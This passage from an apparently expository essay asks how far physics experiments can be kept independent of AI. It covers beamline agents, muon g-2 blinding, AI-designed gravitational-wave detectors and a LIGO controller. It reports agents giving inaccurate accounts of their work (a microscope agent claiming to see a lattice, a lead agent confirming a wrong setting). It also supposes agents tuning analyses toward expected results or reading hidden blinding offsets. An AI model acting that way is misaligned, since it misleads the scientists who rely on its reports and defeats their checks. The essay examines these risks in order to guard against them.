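Agents have got furthest with physical apparatus at synchrotron light sources, where electrons circling in a ring give off X-rays for dozens of experimental stations called beamlines. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, which works on the ring itself at the Advanced Light Source in California. The control system has more than 230,000 channels. In the main example, a user asked the agent to look up the range over which certain magnets had moved in the past three days, move each through that range and back, and measure the height of the electron beam at 30 points along the way.

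The agent found the right channels, wrote and ran the scripts, and plotted the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of an estimated several hours, while the measurements took about an hour, as they would have without the agent. An operator had to approve any access that could change the machine's settings. The beam came out the same in both directions, as the physicists had expected. The agent did this on a working machine, but it was following a detailed request, and the speed-up comes from a single example.

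*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform, now being tested at one beamline of the same facility, that gives an agent access to the motors and detectors. In May 2026 a scientist asked the agent in two sentences for a scan over two motor positions. The agent set up and launched the scan, and a separate statistical program chose the points. In an earlier session, while building a control panel, the agent matched one of the scientist's names for a motor to the wrong device and gave no warning. The scientist corrected it. In a measurement, a mistake like that would attach good readings to the wrong quantity. Lightfall asks for confirmation before large motor movements, and lower-level controllers refuse unsafe commands whoever sends them. These safeguards protect equipment and people but don't check what a reading means.

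AI agents also control two X-ray instruments at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago. Drawing on these agents, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise engineers in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* to build physical limits into the tools instead of trusting the agents to respect them, and to let the operator override the agents at any moment.

Scanning tunnelling microscopy is harder for an agent because it can't see the most important part of the instrument. The microscope images atoms by passing a sharp metal tip over a surface, and image quality depends on the last few atoms of the tip. Operators reshape a bad tip with voltage pulses or by touching it to the surface, without knowing beforehand whether this will help. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026)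 had an expert train an agent to reshape the tip, then left the agent to work alone. It succeeded with two different language models, in 71 minutes with one and 116 minutes with the other. A human expert judged success from the raw images, not from the agent's report.

That precaution was justified. When the researchers secretly fitted a bent tip, the agent at first reported that it could see the atomic lattice, and the operator disagreed. The agent never worked out that the tip was bent, although the human who took over couldn't get a good image either. In another run, the motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, and nobody told the agent. It guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and ordered longer moves. After the operator told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, the agent ordered another 6,000 steps. It didn't know how far they had moved the tip, which later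 analysis put at about 6.5 nanometres.

### Fifty hours at a Brookhaven beamline

Luthra and colleagues give the most detailed record of how a scientist and AI agents divided the work, in X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of agents through three sessions, weeks apart, totaling more than 50 active hours. The samples were mostly films of tiny semiconductor rods, which pack together either lying down in layers or standing up in hexagons. The scientist set the aims, such as finding where one arrangement was strongest or where its boundary ran.

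The agents all ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with different instructions. A lead agent took the scientist's requests and assigned the work. One agent operated the beamline, one analysed the X-ray patterns, one managed the statistical program that chose where to measure next, and one made live plots. Established scientific software did the underlying calculations, and the agents wrote code around it. Setup took about two hours a session, compared with about six previously for a basic experiment of this type at the same beamline. Such experiments usually need three specialists.

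The scientist wrote 16–19% of the messages and less than 1% of the text. The scientist also proposed about a fifth of the ideas, made 31–38% of the decisions and established only 2–3% of the findings. The lead agent proposed about half of the ideas and made more than half of the decisions. Agents established most of the findings, but the scientist's ideas led to code changes more often than the agents' ideas did.

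The three sessions included 392 error corrections. The scientist introduced about one error in 20 and caught about one in seven, often by looking at the plots. In the third session, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres. The scientist noticed that the points on the map still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and an agent then found the fault in the code. The agents also caught human mistakes. When the scientist gave a nominal sample-to-detector distance, the analysis agent used a calibration sample to show that it was inaccurate.

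Luthra and colleagues report that 59–68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. This is encouraging, but it counts only the errors that somebody caught. An error that every agent accepted and the scientist overlooked would not be recorded as a correction, and because the agents shared a model, they could well have accepted the same error. The agents also weren't testing their own theory, so the sessions can't show how often an AI that produced a theory would repeat its mistake in the measurements.

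AI also did most of the audit. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the same company as the model it was auditing, read the transcripts and recorded who had proposed, decided, found and corrected what. It processed each item at least twice, with differently worded instructions. People then labelled samples, including 60 of nearly 4,800 messages, 86 of about 4,800 contributions and a few dozen of the chains linking an error to its correction or an idea to a decision. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, checked all the correction chains and 450 decision chains.

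| What the checkers compared with the audit | People | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a message (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Operational contribution, or one about method or science (same scale) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Chains confirmed in full | 62–86% | 79–94% |

On each measure, the OpenAI models agreed with the audit more than people did. This could be because models apply written definitions more literally, which is how Luthra and colleagues explain a similar gap on another label, or because models from different companies share tendencies, as the studies of correlated errors found. The purpose of a message is hard to judge in any case, since the two human labellers agreed with each other no better (0.47) than with the audit, on a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. The main result held when Luthra and colleagues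 counted only the chains that both OpenAI models had confirmed, as 58–70% of corrections still involved more than one participant. The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern, and even that pattern comes from only one scientist at one beamline.

### What people could still do unaided

| Step | What AI does now | Could a human team do it without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | People set the question; statistical programs choose the next point to measure | Yes |
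| Derivation of the prediction | Learned surrogates in use alongside full simulation | Yes, with conventional computing, but more slowly |
| Design and building of apparatus | Early work on optimising whole detectors | Yes |
| Calibration | Learned programs in use; agents demonstrated at beamlines | Yes |
| Operation and data selection | Learned triggers deployed; agents in use at a few facilities under supervision | Operation, yes; selection at collider rates only with automation |
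| Data reduction | Learned programs in use | Yes, with conventional software and some loss of sensitivity |
| Statistical inference | Learned methods in use; whole analyses by agents at the demonstration stage | Mostly, though some calculations would need simplifying |
| Interpretation | Agents suggest explanations; people judge them | Yes |

People did the tasks that agents have taken on until recently, so the human alternative is well known. Physicists wrote their own scripts at the Advanced Light Source, and microscopists still condition tips by hand, sometimes for hours. Going back would take more time and more specialists, which many laboratories would find expensive, but all of these experiments would still be possible.

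Selection at a collider is different because people are too slow to do it. Somebody who looked at one collision a second would need more than 15 months to get through one second of the LHC's output. The selection has to be automated, but it doesn't have to use machine learning. CMS can select collisions by a fixed rule, such as a minimum total momentum for the jets, on the same fast electronics. Without learned triggers the selection would be worse, and the loss would probably be serious, since *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) predicts that the trigger's limits on time and bandwidth will restrict what physicists can find. But a physicist can read a fixed rule and work out which collisions it rejects, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

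## How far can precision measurement be kept free of AI?

Precision measurement can do almost entirely without AI, and scientists exposed some false beliefs this way before they had computers. To judge whether a residual is too large to blame on error, physicists divide it by its uncertainty:

z = |measured − predicted| / √(σₘ² + σₚ²)

Here σₘ and σₚ are the uncertainties of the measured and predicted values, and z is the size of the residual in standard deviations. Particle physicists usually want a z of at least 5 before they claim a discovery. If the uncertainties are right, chance alone produces a residual that large less than once in a million tries.

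Most of the work in precision measurement goes into getting the uncertainties right. Experimenters draw up an error budget, a list of everything that could shift the result and by how much. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, a philosophical study of precision, argues that random and systematic errors have very different standing in this budget. Random error shows up as scatter between repeated readings, so anybody can calculate it without knowing much physics. Systematic error doesn't show up in this scatter, so somebody has to think of it before it can go in the budget. An AI system or a person with a mistaken belief about the apparatus could leave out an entry that matters.

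### Rayleigh's two densities of nitrogen

Chemists in 1892 believed that removing the oxygen, carbon dioxide and moisture from air left pure nitrogen. If they were right, the difference in density between nitrogen from air and nitrogen from any other source should be zero.

Rayleigh's *Density of Nitrogen*, a letter to *Nature* that year, described two ways of preparing the gas. In the first, he passed air over red-hot copper, which took up the oxygen. In the second, which the chemist William Ramsay had suggested, he bubbled the air through liquid ammonia before it reached the furnace. *On an anomaly encountered in determinations of the density of nitrogen gas* (1894) explained that the hydrogen in the ammonia then combined with the oxygen and left the copper unaltered. The ammonia also released nitrogen, so part of the second sample did not come from air. That sample was lighter by about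 one part in 1,000, a difference Rayleigh judged to be entirely outside his experimental error.

He could not explain the gap and asked the journal's readers for suggestions. He had already tested two explanations himself. Leftover oxygen would have made the first sample too heavy, but causing the gap would have taken about 1% oxygen, and a chemical test found none. Leftover hydrogen would have made the second sample too light. To test this, he added one or two thousandths of hydrogen by volume to the first kind of gas, roughly enough to cause the gap, and sent it through the same purification. The density didn't change, so the apparatus was removing the hydrogen.

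Another possibility was that some nitrogen molecules in the lighter gas had split into single atoms. Rayleigh's test for this, described in a later lecture reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, was to keep the gas for a long time and see whether its density changed, since the atoms ought to recombine.

The cause was argon, a gas heavier than nitrogen that makes up nearly 1% of air. In the second sample, nitrogen from the ammonia had diluted the argon. Henry Cavendish had found the gas a century earlier, when about 1/120 of an air sample remained after he removed the nitrogen and oxygen, but he attached little importance to it. Rayleigh received the 1904 Nobel Prize in physics for his part in the discovery (Le Moyne College, *Rayleigh nitrogen contaminants*).

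Repeating the first method in another laboratory would not have exposed the error. A physicist named Leduc had recently used that method, and his density agreed closely with Rayleigh's because both men had weighed argon along with the nitrogen. Making the gas a second way exposed the error, much as a second table of corrections had for Tycho. A modern teaching laboratory could supply everything needed for either preparation.

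### The magnetism of the muon

Modern precision experiments are far more complicated. The measurement of the muon's magnetism at Fermilab, near Chicago, is among the most thoroughly documented. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. Paul Dirac's theory predicted that g would be exactly 2 for a particle of this type. The real value is about 0.1% higher because the muon interacts with short-lived "virtual" particles of every kind that exists. Physicists write this fractional excess as a = (g − 2)/2. An undiscovered particle would change a, so a difference between the measured and predicted values could show that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, is incomplete. In most proposed theories, the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to such particles as the electron is.

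At Fermilab, muons circled in a magnetic ring with a radius of about 7 metres. A muon's spin direction turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference in rates is proportional to both a and the magnetic field. When a muon decays, it tends to emit a positron along its spin, so the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rises and falls about every 4.4 microseconds. Physicists determined the frequency of this oscillation from more than 300 billion positrons and measured the field with magnetic resonance probes calibrated against protons in water.

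The collaboration announced its final value in June 2025, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The value of a is 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion (ppb). Limited statistics contribute 98 ppb, systematic errors 78, and constants taken from other experiments 22. The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares.

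Several corrections were larger than the final uncertainty. Electric fields in the ring, for example, shifted the frequency by 318–382 ppb in the last three years' data. The collaboration calculated this correction both from the positron detectors and from trackers that reconstructed the positrons' paths. It then put thin fibres into the beam during special runs to measure the muons directly, and the results agreed to within 13 ppb.

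In the analysis of the muons' frequency, the technique closest to machine learning is Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve to scattered points without assuming a formula. One of the eight analysis groups used it to describe how oscillations of the beam died away, and the others used splines or explicit formulas. Seven groups' results went into the final average. By a calculation from the published values, leaving out the group that used Gaussian process regression would move the frequency by roughly 3 to 17 ppb, depending on the data set. The uncertainty for those years was 139 ppb, so the experiment could have done without the technique.

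### A prediction that moved

The measurement has been stable for two decades, but conclusions about whether it agrees with the Standard Model have changed. The Standard Model's prediction is difficult to calculate because it includes a contribution from hadrons, particles made of quarks, for which the usual approximations don't work. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2020) reviewed two methods for determining this contribution. In the data-driven method, physicists infer it from other experiments, mainly collisions of electrons and positrons that produce hadrons. In the lattice method, they divide space and time into a grid and use supercomputers to calculate the contribution from the theory of quarks.

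The 2020 prediction used the data-driven value. Fermilab's first result came out 3.3 standard deviations above it, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), and the discrepancy was 4.2 once physicists included an earlier experiment at Brookhaven. Isaac, writing in 2022, described this as pointing the way to new physics. Then Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, updated the prediction using the lattice value. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) compares the figures, given here in units of 10⁻¹¹:

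| Quantity | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hadronic part, data-driven (2020) | 6,931 | 40 |
| Hadronic part, lattice (2025) | 7,132 | 61 |
| Predicted a (2025) | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured a, world average | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

With the 2025 prediction, the residual is 38.5 and z is 0.6, so there is no sign of a new particle. Using the older hadronic value instead would raise the residual to about 240 and z to more than 5, which many physicists would have called a discovery. The two hadronic values differ by 2.8 times their combined uncertainty, so at least one of them probably has an error that its stated uncertainty doesn't include. Because the prediction's uncertainty is now about four times the measurement's, measuring the muon more precisely would make the comparison only slightly more precise.

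AI could enter the prediction more easily than the measurement in the ring. MUonE, a proposed experiment at CERN, would measure the hadronic contribution in a new way, by scattering muons off electrons. *GNN-based track reconstruction for MUonE experiment* (2026) reports a study on simulated data that used a neural network to reconstruct the particles' paths. If MUonE uses this method, part of the prediction will depend on a learned program. Grosso and colleagues also mention AI models that choose samples in lattice calculations. They argue that a poor model wastes computing time but does not bias the answer, which makes this use fairly safe.

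### The pull of the accepted value

Keeping AI out does not make a measurement independent, because people are also influenced by the answer they expect. Isaac's main example is the speed of light. In 1935 an experiment begun by Albert Michelson gave 299,774 kilometres a second. Three measurements by another method, between 1937 and 1941, gave 299,771, 299,771 and 299,776. Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values for physical constants, settled on 299,776, plus or minus 4, but the correct figure is 299,792.

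Birge later counted eight results from six investigators and four methods, which had agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied. He concluded that experimenters look for faults in their apparatus until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stop. Birge had contributed to the problem himself by calculating the uncertainty of the Michelson data from only the observations he judged good, which gave 6. All the data would have given about 13, and with that uncertainty the modern value would not have looked surprising.

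The correction came partly from people who weren't trying to measure the speed of light. British engineers who guided wartime bombers by radar found that the official value gave wrong distances. After the war, Carl Aslakson found the same problem with an American radar system for surveying. He used distances measured on the ground to calculate the speed of light and got 299,792.4 km/s. At the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair had separately analysed the discrepancies, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

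It is less clear how common such drift is. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Drift would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary overconfidence. Physicists also often tell how later measurements of the electron's charge rose slowly from Robert Millikan's low value of 1913. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* disputes this, finding only two experiments by other methods that seem tied to Millikan's figure, and the error bar of one includes the modern value.

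An AI system could drift in the same way. Grosso and colleagues describe analysis agents that examine their output, change the code and run it again "until obtaining physically sensible results", which is very close to Birge's account of his colleagues. An agent with access to the literature can find the accepted value of nearly every quantity and could stop revising its analysis when it reaches that value. If it is testing its own theory, it could stop when the result supports the theory.

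### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis removes the stopping point by hiding how close the result is to any expected value. The muon collaboration did this in stages.

1. Before taking data, somebody outside the analysis set the clock that timed the detectors slightly slow. It ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz instead of 40. Without knowing the rate, nobody could convert the recorded times into a true frequency. The *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) names the two people who set the clock and checked its stability, Greg Bock and Joe Lykken.
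2. Each of the five analysis teams added a secret software offset of its own, so the teams could not steer towards one another's answers either.
3. The teams finished their analyses and error budgets, and reviewers went through them.
4. The teams switched to a common offset, compared results and exchanged data. This uncovered a mistake in one group's treatment of the beam, which changed its result by a few ppb.
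5. The collaboration removed the clock offset last. For the 2021 result, Isaac reports, it did so only after deciding to publish.

The clock's possible settings spanned 50,000 ppb, about 400 times the final uncertainty, so an analyst who wanted to match an earlier result could not aim for it.

Blinding would work just as well on an AI analyst, provided that the AI can't find the offset. If the offset is stored in software, an agent with access to the files might read it. The clock setting was safer because only two people knew it and the analysis did not need it until the end.

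But blinding doesn't protect against an error that all the teams share. The detectors' power supplies took a few microseconds to recover after each particle, which made the next readings slightly low. This biased the frequency by 21–46 ppb in the last three years' data and affected every positron-based analysis. The collaboration had seen signs of a slow effect in its earlier data but did not know the cause, and had only allowed for it in the error budget. Physicists confirmed the explanation by firing lasers at one detector station in patterns that mimicked real activity, and then corrected the older results by 40–60 ppb. Comparing the teams' answers could not have shown the size of the part of the error they shared.

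Under the stricter rule from Grosso and colleagues, agents tune only on simulated data and run once on the real data, so they can't adjust their methods to chance fluctuations. The single run on real data can also reveal bugs that didn't show up in simulation. But a simulation contains only the effects that somebody put in, and the muon teams learned about the power supplies from real data. If the AI that produced the theory also wrote the simulation, the simulation would contain that AI's mistakes too. Where a laboratory can physically hide the answer, it seems better to let the agent work on real data with a secret offset. Simulation-only tuning suits the many experiments where no single number can be shifted.

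### Explaining the residual away

The main weakness of precision measurement is that defenders of a theory can blame a residual on an auxiliary assumption, as Le Verrier did when he proposed the planet Vulcan. He could give Vulcan whatever mass and orbit would produce Mercury's extra motion.

A language model could write dozens of such explanations in an afternoon, each with a quantity adjusted to close the gap exactly. There is little evidence yet about how AI systems behave when a residual counts against their own theory, but the microscope agent did something similar on a small scale when it blamed the tip's position for a problem caused by a jammed motor.

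Having many explanations for a residual is fine as long as somebody tests them on something other than the residual they were invented to remove. Rayleigh published his letter to get more explanations, and the right one, an unknown gas in the air, must have seemed no more likely than split molecules. Neptune was also first proposed to save Newton's theory of gravity. Each of the following explanations could be tested separately. An oxygen impurity had to be about 1%, so Rayleigh could look for it. Vulcan had to cross the face of the Sun from time to time. Hall's altered exponent had to fit the Moon's motion as well, and it didn't.

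A reasonable rule is to count the residual against the theory until the new assumption has passed a test of its own. Under this rule, the residual in Uranus's orbit would have counted against Newton's theory until observers found Neptune, which seems a small drawback. When an AI system supplies the assumptions, someone else should run the test, because a system that misunderstands the apparatus may also misunderstand the check. The test also has to be harder to pass when there are many candidate assumptions, since a few false ones will otherwise pass by luck.

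The rule doesn't settle the muon case. The 2020 review had already covered lattice calculations, which were not invented to close the gap. But lattice theorists knew from the Brookhaven result roughly which value would close it, so Birge's worry applies to calculations as well as to measurements. MUonE would properly test the new value because it would measure the disputed contribution separately.

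### Step by step

The table applies this to a hypothetical case in which the muon measurement tests an AI system's proposed replacement for the Standard Model.

| Step | What the muon experiment relied on | Opening for an error from the producing system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | A quantity that physicists had measured for decades | Large: the system already knows the answer |
| Derivation of the prediction | Two methods that disagree | Large: it can choose the favourable input |
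| Design and building of apparatus | A ring and detectors that people designed | Small |
| Calibration | Water probes and laser pulses | Small, if people keep the standards |
| Operation and data selection | Fixed energy thresholds and a secret clock | Small |
| Data reduction | Four reconstruction methods, in conventional software | Small now; larger if one model writes all the code |
| Statistical inference | Conventional fits by several teams | Small, with blinding |
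| Interpretation | People, who still disagree about the prediction | Large: new assumptions cost almost nothing |

The apparatus and the analysis are therefore easier to protect. Foreknowledge is harder to guard against, because a secret clock cannot hide a number that has already been published. A theory with one adjustable constant can match the muon's magnetism to every published digit. Physicists face the same problem with the electron, whose magnetism they use to work out the strength of the electromagnetic force. The electron's magnetism can test the theory only because experiments with caesium and rubidium atoms measure that strength separately. An AI-written theory would likewise need its constants fixed beforehand from other data, and it would have to predict a number that nobody has published.

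Many theories can't be tested this way. Co-Scientist's explanation of how superbugs spread resistance did not predict a number to nine digits, and few ideas in biology do. Without a precise prediction there is no meaningful residual, however carefully people keep AI out of the measurement.

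## Do new instruments give an independent view if AI helps design them?

An AI system can look up the measured value of the muon's magnetism and fit a theory to it. It can't do this with something nobody has observed yet, which is the main reason to test theories with new instruments. But AI now helps to design instruments, control them and turn their signals into images. Design is the least worrying of these jobs, because people can check even a very strange instrument on things they already know. Image reconstruction is the most worrying, because the software may add features the instrument didn't detect, based on its built-in or learned assumptions.

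### What the telescope added

Ptolemy and his successors chose their circles to match the planets' positions. They had no reason to match the shape of Venus, because nobody could see it. The planet's disk is about 10 arcseconds across when it is beyond the Sun and a little over 60 when closest to the Earth, and the eye can barely make out anything smaller than 60. The theory still implied that an observer should never see more than a crescent, because Ptolemy's Venus never gets beyond the Sun.

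On 5 December 1610, Galileo's former student Benedetto Castelli wrote to him that a telescope should be able to confirm Copernicus's theory by showing the phases of Venus. Galileo gave his first account of the phases on 30 December. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021), a polemical work, questions whether Galileo had thought of looking for them before the letter came. Whoever had the idea, nobody had adjusted Copernicus's theory or its rival to fit what the telescope showed.

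The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system but did not show that the Earth moves. Graney points out in *Galileo's Double Star* that they fitted Tycho's system just as well, since Venus also circles the Sun in that system. A new instrument can only expose a false theory if the theory and its rivals disagree about what the instrument will show.

### Steeples and stars

Early users checked the telescope on distant objects they could walk up to. The Analog Antiquarian quotes a Dutch court chronicler who reported that from a tower in The Hague one could see the clock of Delft and the church windows of Leiden. In April 1611 Galileo demonstrated his telescope at a villa outside Rome. According to *Reading through Galileo's telescope* (2009), one guest, Julius Caesar Lagalla, read an inscription at least two miles away, including the full stops between the letters.

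Lagalla still disputed what the telescope showed on the Moon. Others went further. IMSS's *Martin Horky* describes how Horky and the astronomer Giovanni Antonio Magini dismissed Jupiter's moons as an optical illusion. They were wrong about the moons, but it was reasonable to ask whether an instrument that worked on buildings would also work on the sky, and it did not work on stars.

Around 1617 Galileo measured the two stars of Mizar, in the Plough. They looked 6 and 4 arcseconds wide, with their centres 15 arcseconds apart. He assumed that both were as large as the Sun, which looks 1,800 arcseconds wide, and concluded that they were 300 and 450 times as far away as the Sun. At those distances, the Earth's yearly motion should have shifted the nearer star by about 11.5 arcminutes either way and the farther one by 7.6. The stars should have moved past each other by several arcminutes, many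 times the gap between them, but they did not move. Graney argues that, on Galileo's own figures, this was strong evidence that the Earth stands still, but Galileo didn't publish it.

The disks led Galileo to vastly underestimate how far away the stars were. Light spreads slightly as it passes through a narrow opening, so a small telescope turns even a point of light into a disk a few arcseconds wide. *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) calls a star's appearance in such an instrument "entirely spurious". *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong* (2009) argues that what a skilled observer could see through a telescope at the time seemed to favour Tycho's Earth-centred system over the Copernican one.

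Galileo's way of judging distance from apparent size works well for steeples and ships, which look much larger than the blur caused by diffraction. Testing it on more steeples would not have revealed the problem. Looking at a tiny lamp on a distant hill might have, because its disk would have been far too large for a lamp. A wider telescope might have too, because it makes the disks smaller. But without a theory of diffraction, people had little reason to try either.

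### Searching for a better detector

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Each of LIGO's two American observatories detects them by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms at right angles and recombining it. A passing wave changes the arms' relative length, which changes how the two beams interfere. Even the strongest signals are equivalent to a mirror moving about 10⁻¹⁹ metres.

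LIGO's layout is one of a huge number of possibilities. Ten mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, each with adjustable distances and reflectivities. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, made these layouts easier to search by starting from one overcomplicated layout that contains many simpler ones.

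The quasi-universal interferometer is a square grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter or a one-way optical device in the middle and four mirrors around it. Lasers and sources of "squeezed" light, which has less quantum noise, feed the grid from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the computer can remove a part by adjusting a number. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one of five by five has up to 463. With the right settings, the grid reproduces Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO.

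A program called Finesse simulates each setting and calculates S(f), the noise at frequency f divided by the detector's response to a gravitational wave. The search tries to make S small across a chosen band without putting too much light through any component. In simplified form, it minimises

loss = average of log S(f) over the band + penalties for excessive light power.

The search algorithm, Urania, keeps a pool of thousands of designs and improves about 1,000 at a time using the gradient of the loss. It selects better designs more often, adds a little noise to avoid getting stuck, and removes parts that make no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Urania uses numerical optimisation and no language model, so it is less likely to share an error with the AI that produced the theory.

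For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues also retuned more than 50 settings of the Voyager design for each band, so any design that beat the retuned version had to have a better layout as well as better settings.

| Target | Band | Largest gain in sensitivity over the retuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
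| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The paper refers to 50 winning designs, but its breakdown by target adds up to 59, the same number as in its plot of the published collection. All of them are simulations, and nobody has built one as a working observatory. The gains in the table leave out thermal noise, the random motion of warm mirror coatings.

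### What physicists could explain

The physicists studied several of the best designs and simplified three by hand. Most of the designs they examined are unusual in shining light into each arm from the side. LIGO instead sends one laser through a central beamsplitter into both arms. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Much like earlier human proposals, it sends the signal through a 3-kilometre filter cavity, but it also returns a little of the light to the interferometer, which improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

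The supernova design was stranger but still understandable. It passes the signal through a small cavity with 10-gram mirrors, which are light enough for the laser beam to move. This amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues recognised it as a new form of the "optical spring", a known effect. They found the design for neutron-star mergers the least intuitive of the three, and their simplified version lost half of the original's sensitivity. They did not give similar explanations for most of the designs in the collection.

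Krenn and Champion (2026) write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that it usually takes weeks to understand the physics of a computer-designed experiment. They also say that laboratories have carried out numerous experiments designed by Krenn's programs. This is the designer's own account, and it covers his work in general, including quantum optics, rather than gravitational-wave detectors in particular.

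A laboratory can calibrate an instrument without understanding it, just as Hacking's biologists could use microscopes without knowing much optics. But Galileo's trouble with Mizar shows why understanding helps: people who don't know how a design works may not think of the input that would make it give a wrong reading. A few weeks spent studying the design seems short compared with the years it would take to build an observatory.

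The search also produced flawed designs. When it checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the designs had very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies and nowhere else. When the physicists calculated the thermal noise of their simplified designs, they found far too much in those with short cavities and had to repeat the optimisation with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres.

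If somebody had built these designs, they would have had a disappointing detector, not a false discovery. A more serious problem could arise if the AI that produced the theory also chose the detector's frequency band. An instrument designed for 200–1,000 Hz detects little at 3,000 Hz, so a false theory that put all the interesting signals in the lower band could lead to a detector that misses the evidence against the theory. Physicists chose the bands in this work, and they should probably keep doing so.

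### Faster searches

Finesse is slow, so later work trained a neural network to imitate it. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, started with a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which stayed within the limits on light power. The network learned from these designs to predict sensitivity and power, then proposed better ones. For five rounds, Finesse checked the proposals and the network trained on the corrected results.

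For the largest grid, the surrogate network cut the time to reach a given sensitivity from about 32 hours to about 3.5, and the number of Finesse runs from 25.6 million to 2.2 million. The network can be wrong without doing much harm, because Finesse still checks the designs. However, if Finesse leaves out an effect, the network will too, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to choose sites as well. Its program placed two imaginary detectors in the Spanish countryside, weighing longer arms against tunnels, bridges and villages. People then inspected the best layouts and moved some by up to 500 metres. This study is also a simulation, simplified by ignoring the Earth's curvature when placing the arms.

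### A learned controller on real mirrors

AI control is further along than AI design because it has run on a working observatory. LIGO's mirrors hang from pendulums that absorb most ground vibration above 10 Hz. At lower frequencies, a control system holds the mirrors steady by measuring their angles and correcting them with electromagnets. The angle sensors work well at frequencies below a few hertz, but between 10 and 30 Hz they pick up mostly noise. The controller passes some of this noise to the mirrors, and the shaking drowns out gravitational waves in the same band.

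In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to improve control of the observatory's mirrors. They trained it in a simulation based on measurements of the real system. Three filters each scored its behaviour from 0 to 1: one for keeping the mirrors aligned, one for low noise between 8 and 30 Hz, and one for avoiding noise above 40 Hz. The reward was the product of the scores, so a high score on one filter couldn't make up for failure on another. The network did no further learning once it was running on the observatory.

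The team tested the RL controller at LIGO's Livingston site in Louisiana in 2024, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO*. It controlled one motion, a nodding of the mirrors that is common to both arms and is the hardest to stabilise. Control noise between 10 and 30 Hz was more than 30 times lower than with the standard controller, which ran before and after the test, and up to 100 times lower in parts of the band.

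These figures are for the noise from one control loop, and LIGO's total sensitivity depends on many other noise sources. The main comparison covered just over ten minutes, and other runs brought the total to well over an hour. Google DeepMind, which helped develop the method, says the controllers worked as well on the hardware as in simulation. LIGO describes the method as "still a proof-of-concept".

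A controller could in principle create a false signal, because it moves the mirrors. If the laser beam hits a mirror a distance y from its axis of rotation and the mirror turns by an angle θ, the length of the arm appears to change by

ΔL = y × θ.

If the beam hits the mirror 1 millimetre off centre, turning the mirror by 10⁻¹⁶ radians changes the measured length by 10⁻¹⁹ metres, as much as the loudest gravitational waves do. Buchli and colleagues also found that the network's noise varied somewhat over time, and a brief burst of noise is easier to mistake for an event than steady noise is. But people can record every command the controller sends and compare the commands with any suspicious signal. They can also switch back to the standard controller, which engineers designed by hand and improved over more than a decade.

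### When software fills in the picture

A learned reconstruction has a different weakness. It takes incomplete or noisy readings and works out what probably caused them, using what it has learned from earlier examples. In the simplest case, with one quantity and bell-shaped errors, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × measured + (1 − w) × expected, with w = s² / (s² + n²).

Here s is how much the training examples vary and n is the noise in a reading. Suppose a false theory predicts 10, the true value is 6, and the software was trained on simulations that assumed the theory, with values scattered around 10 by s = 1. If n = 2, then w is 0.2 and the software reports 9.2 on average. Averaging a thousand separate reconstructions still gives about 9.2, whereas the average of the raw readings approaches 6. The false theory would look nearly right, and a true rival that predicted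 6 would look badly wrong.

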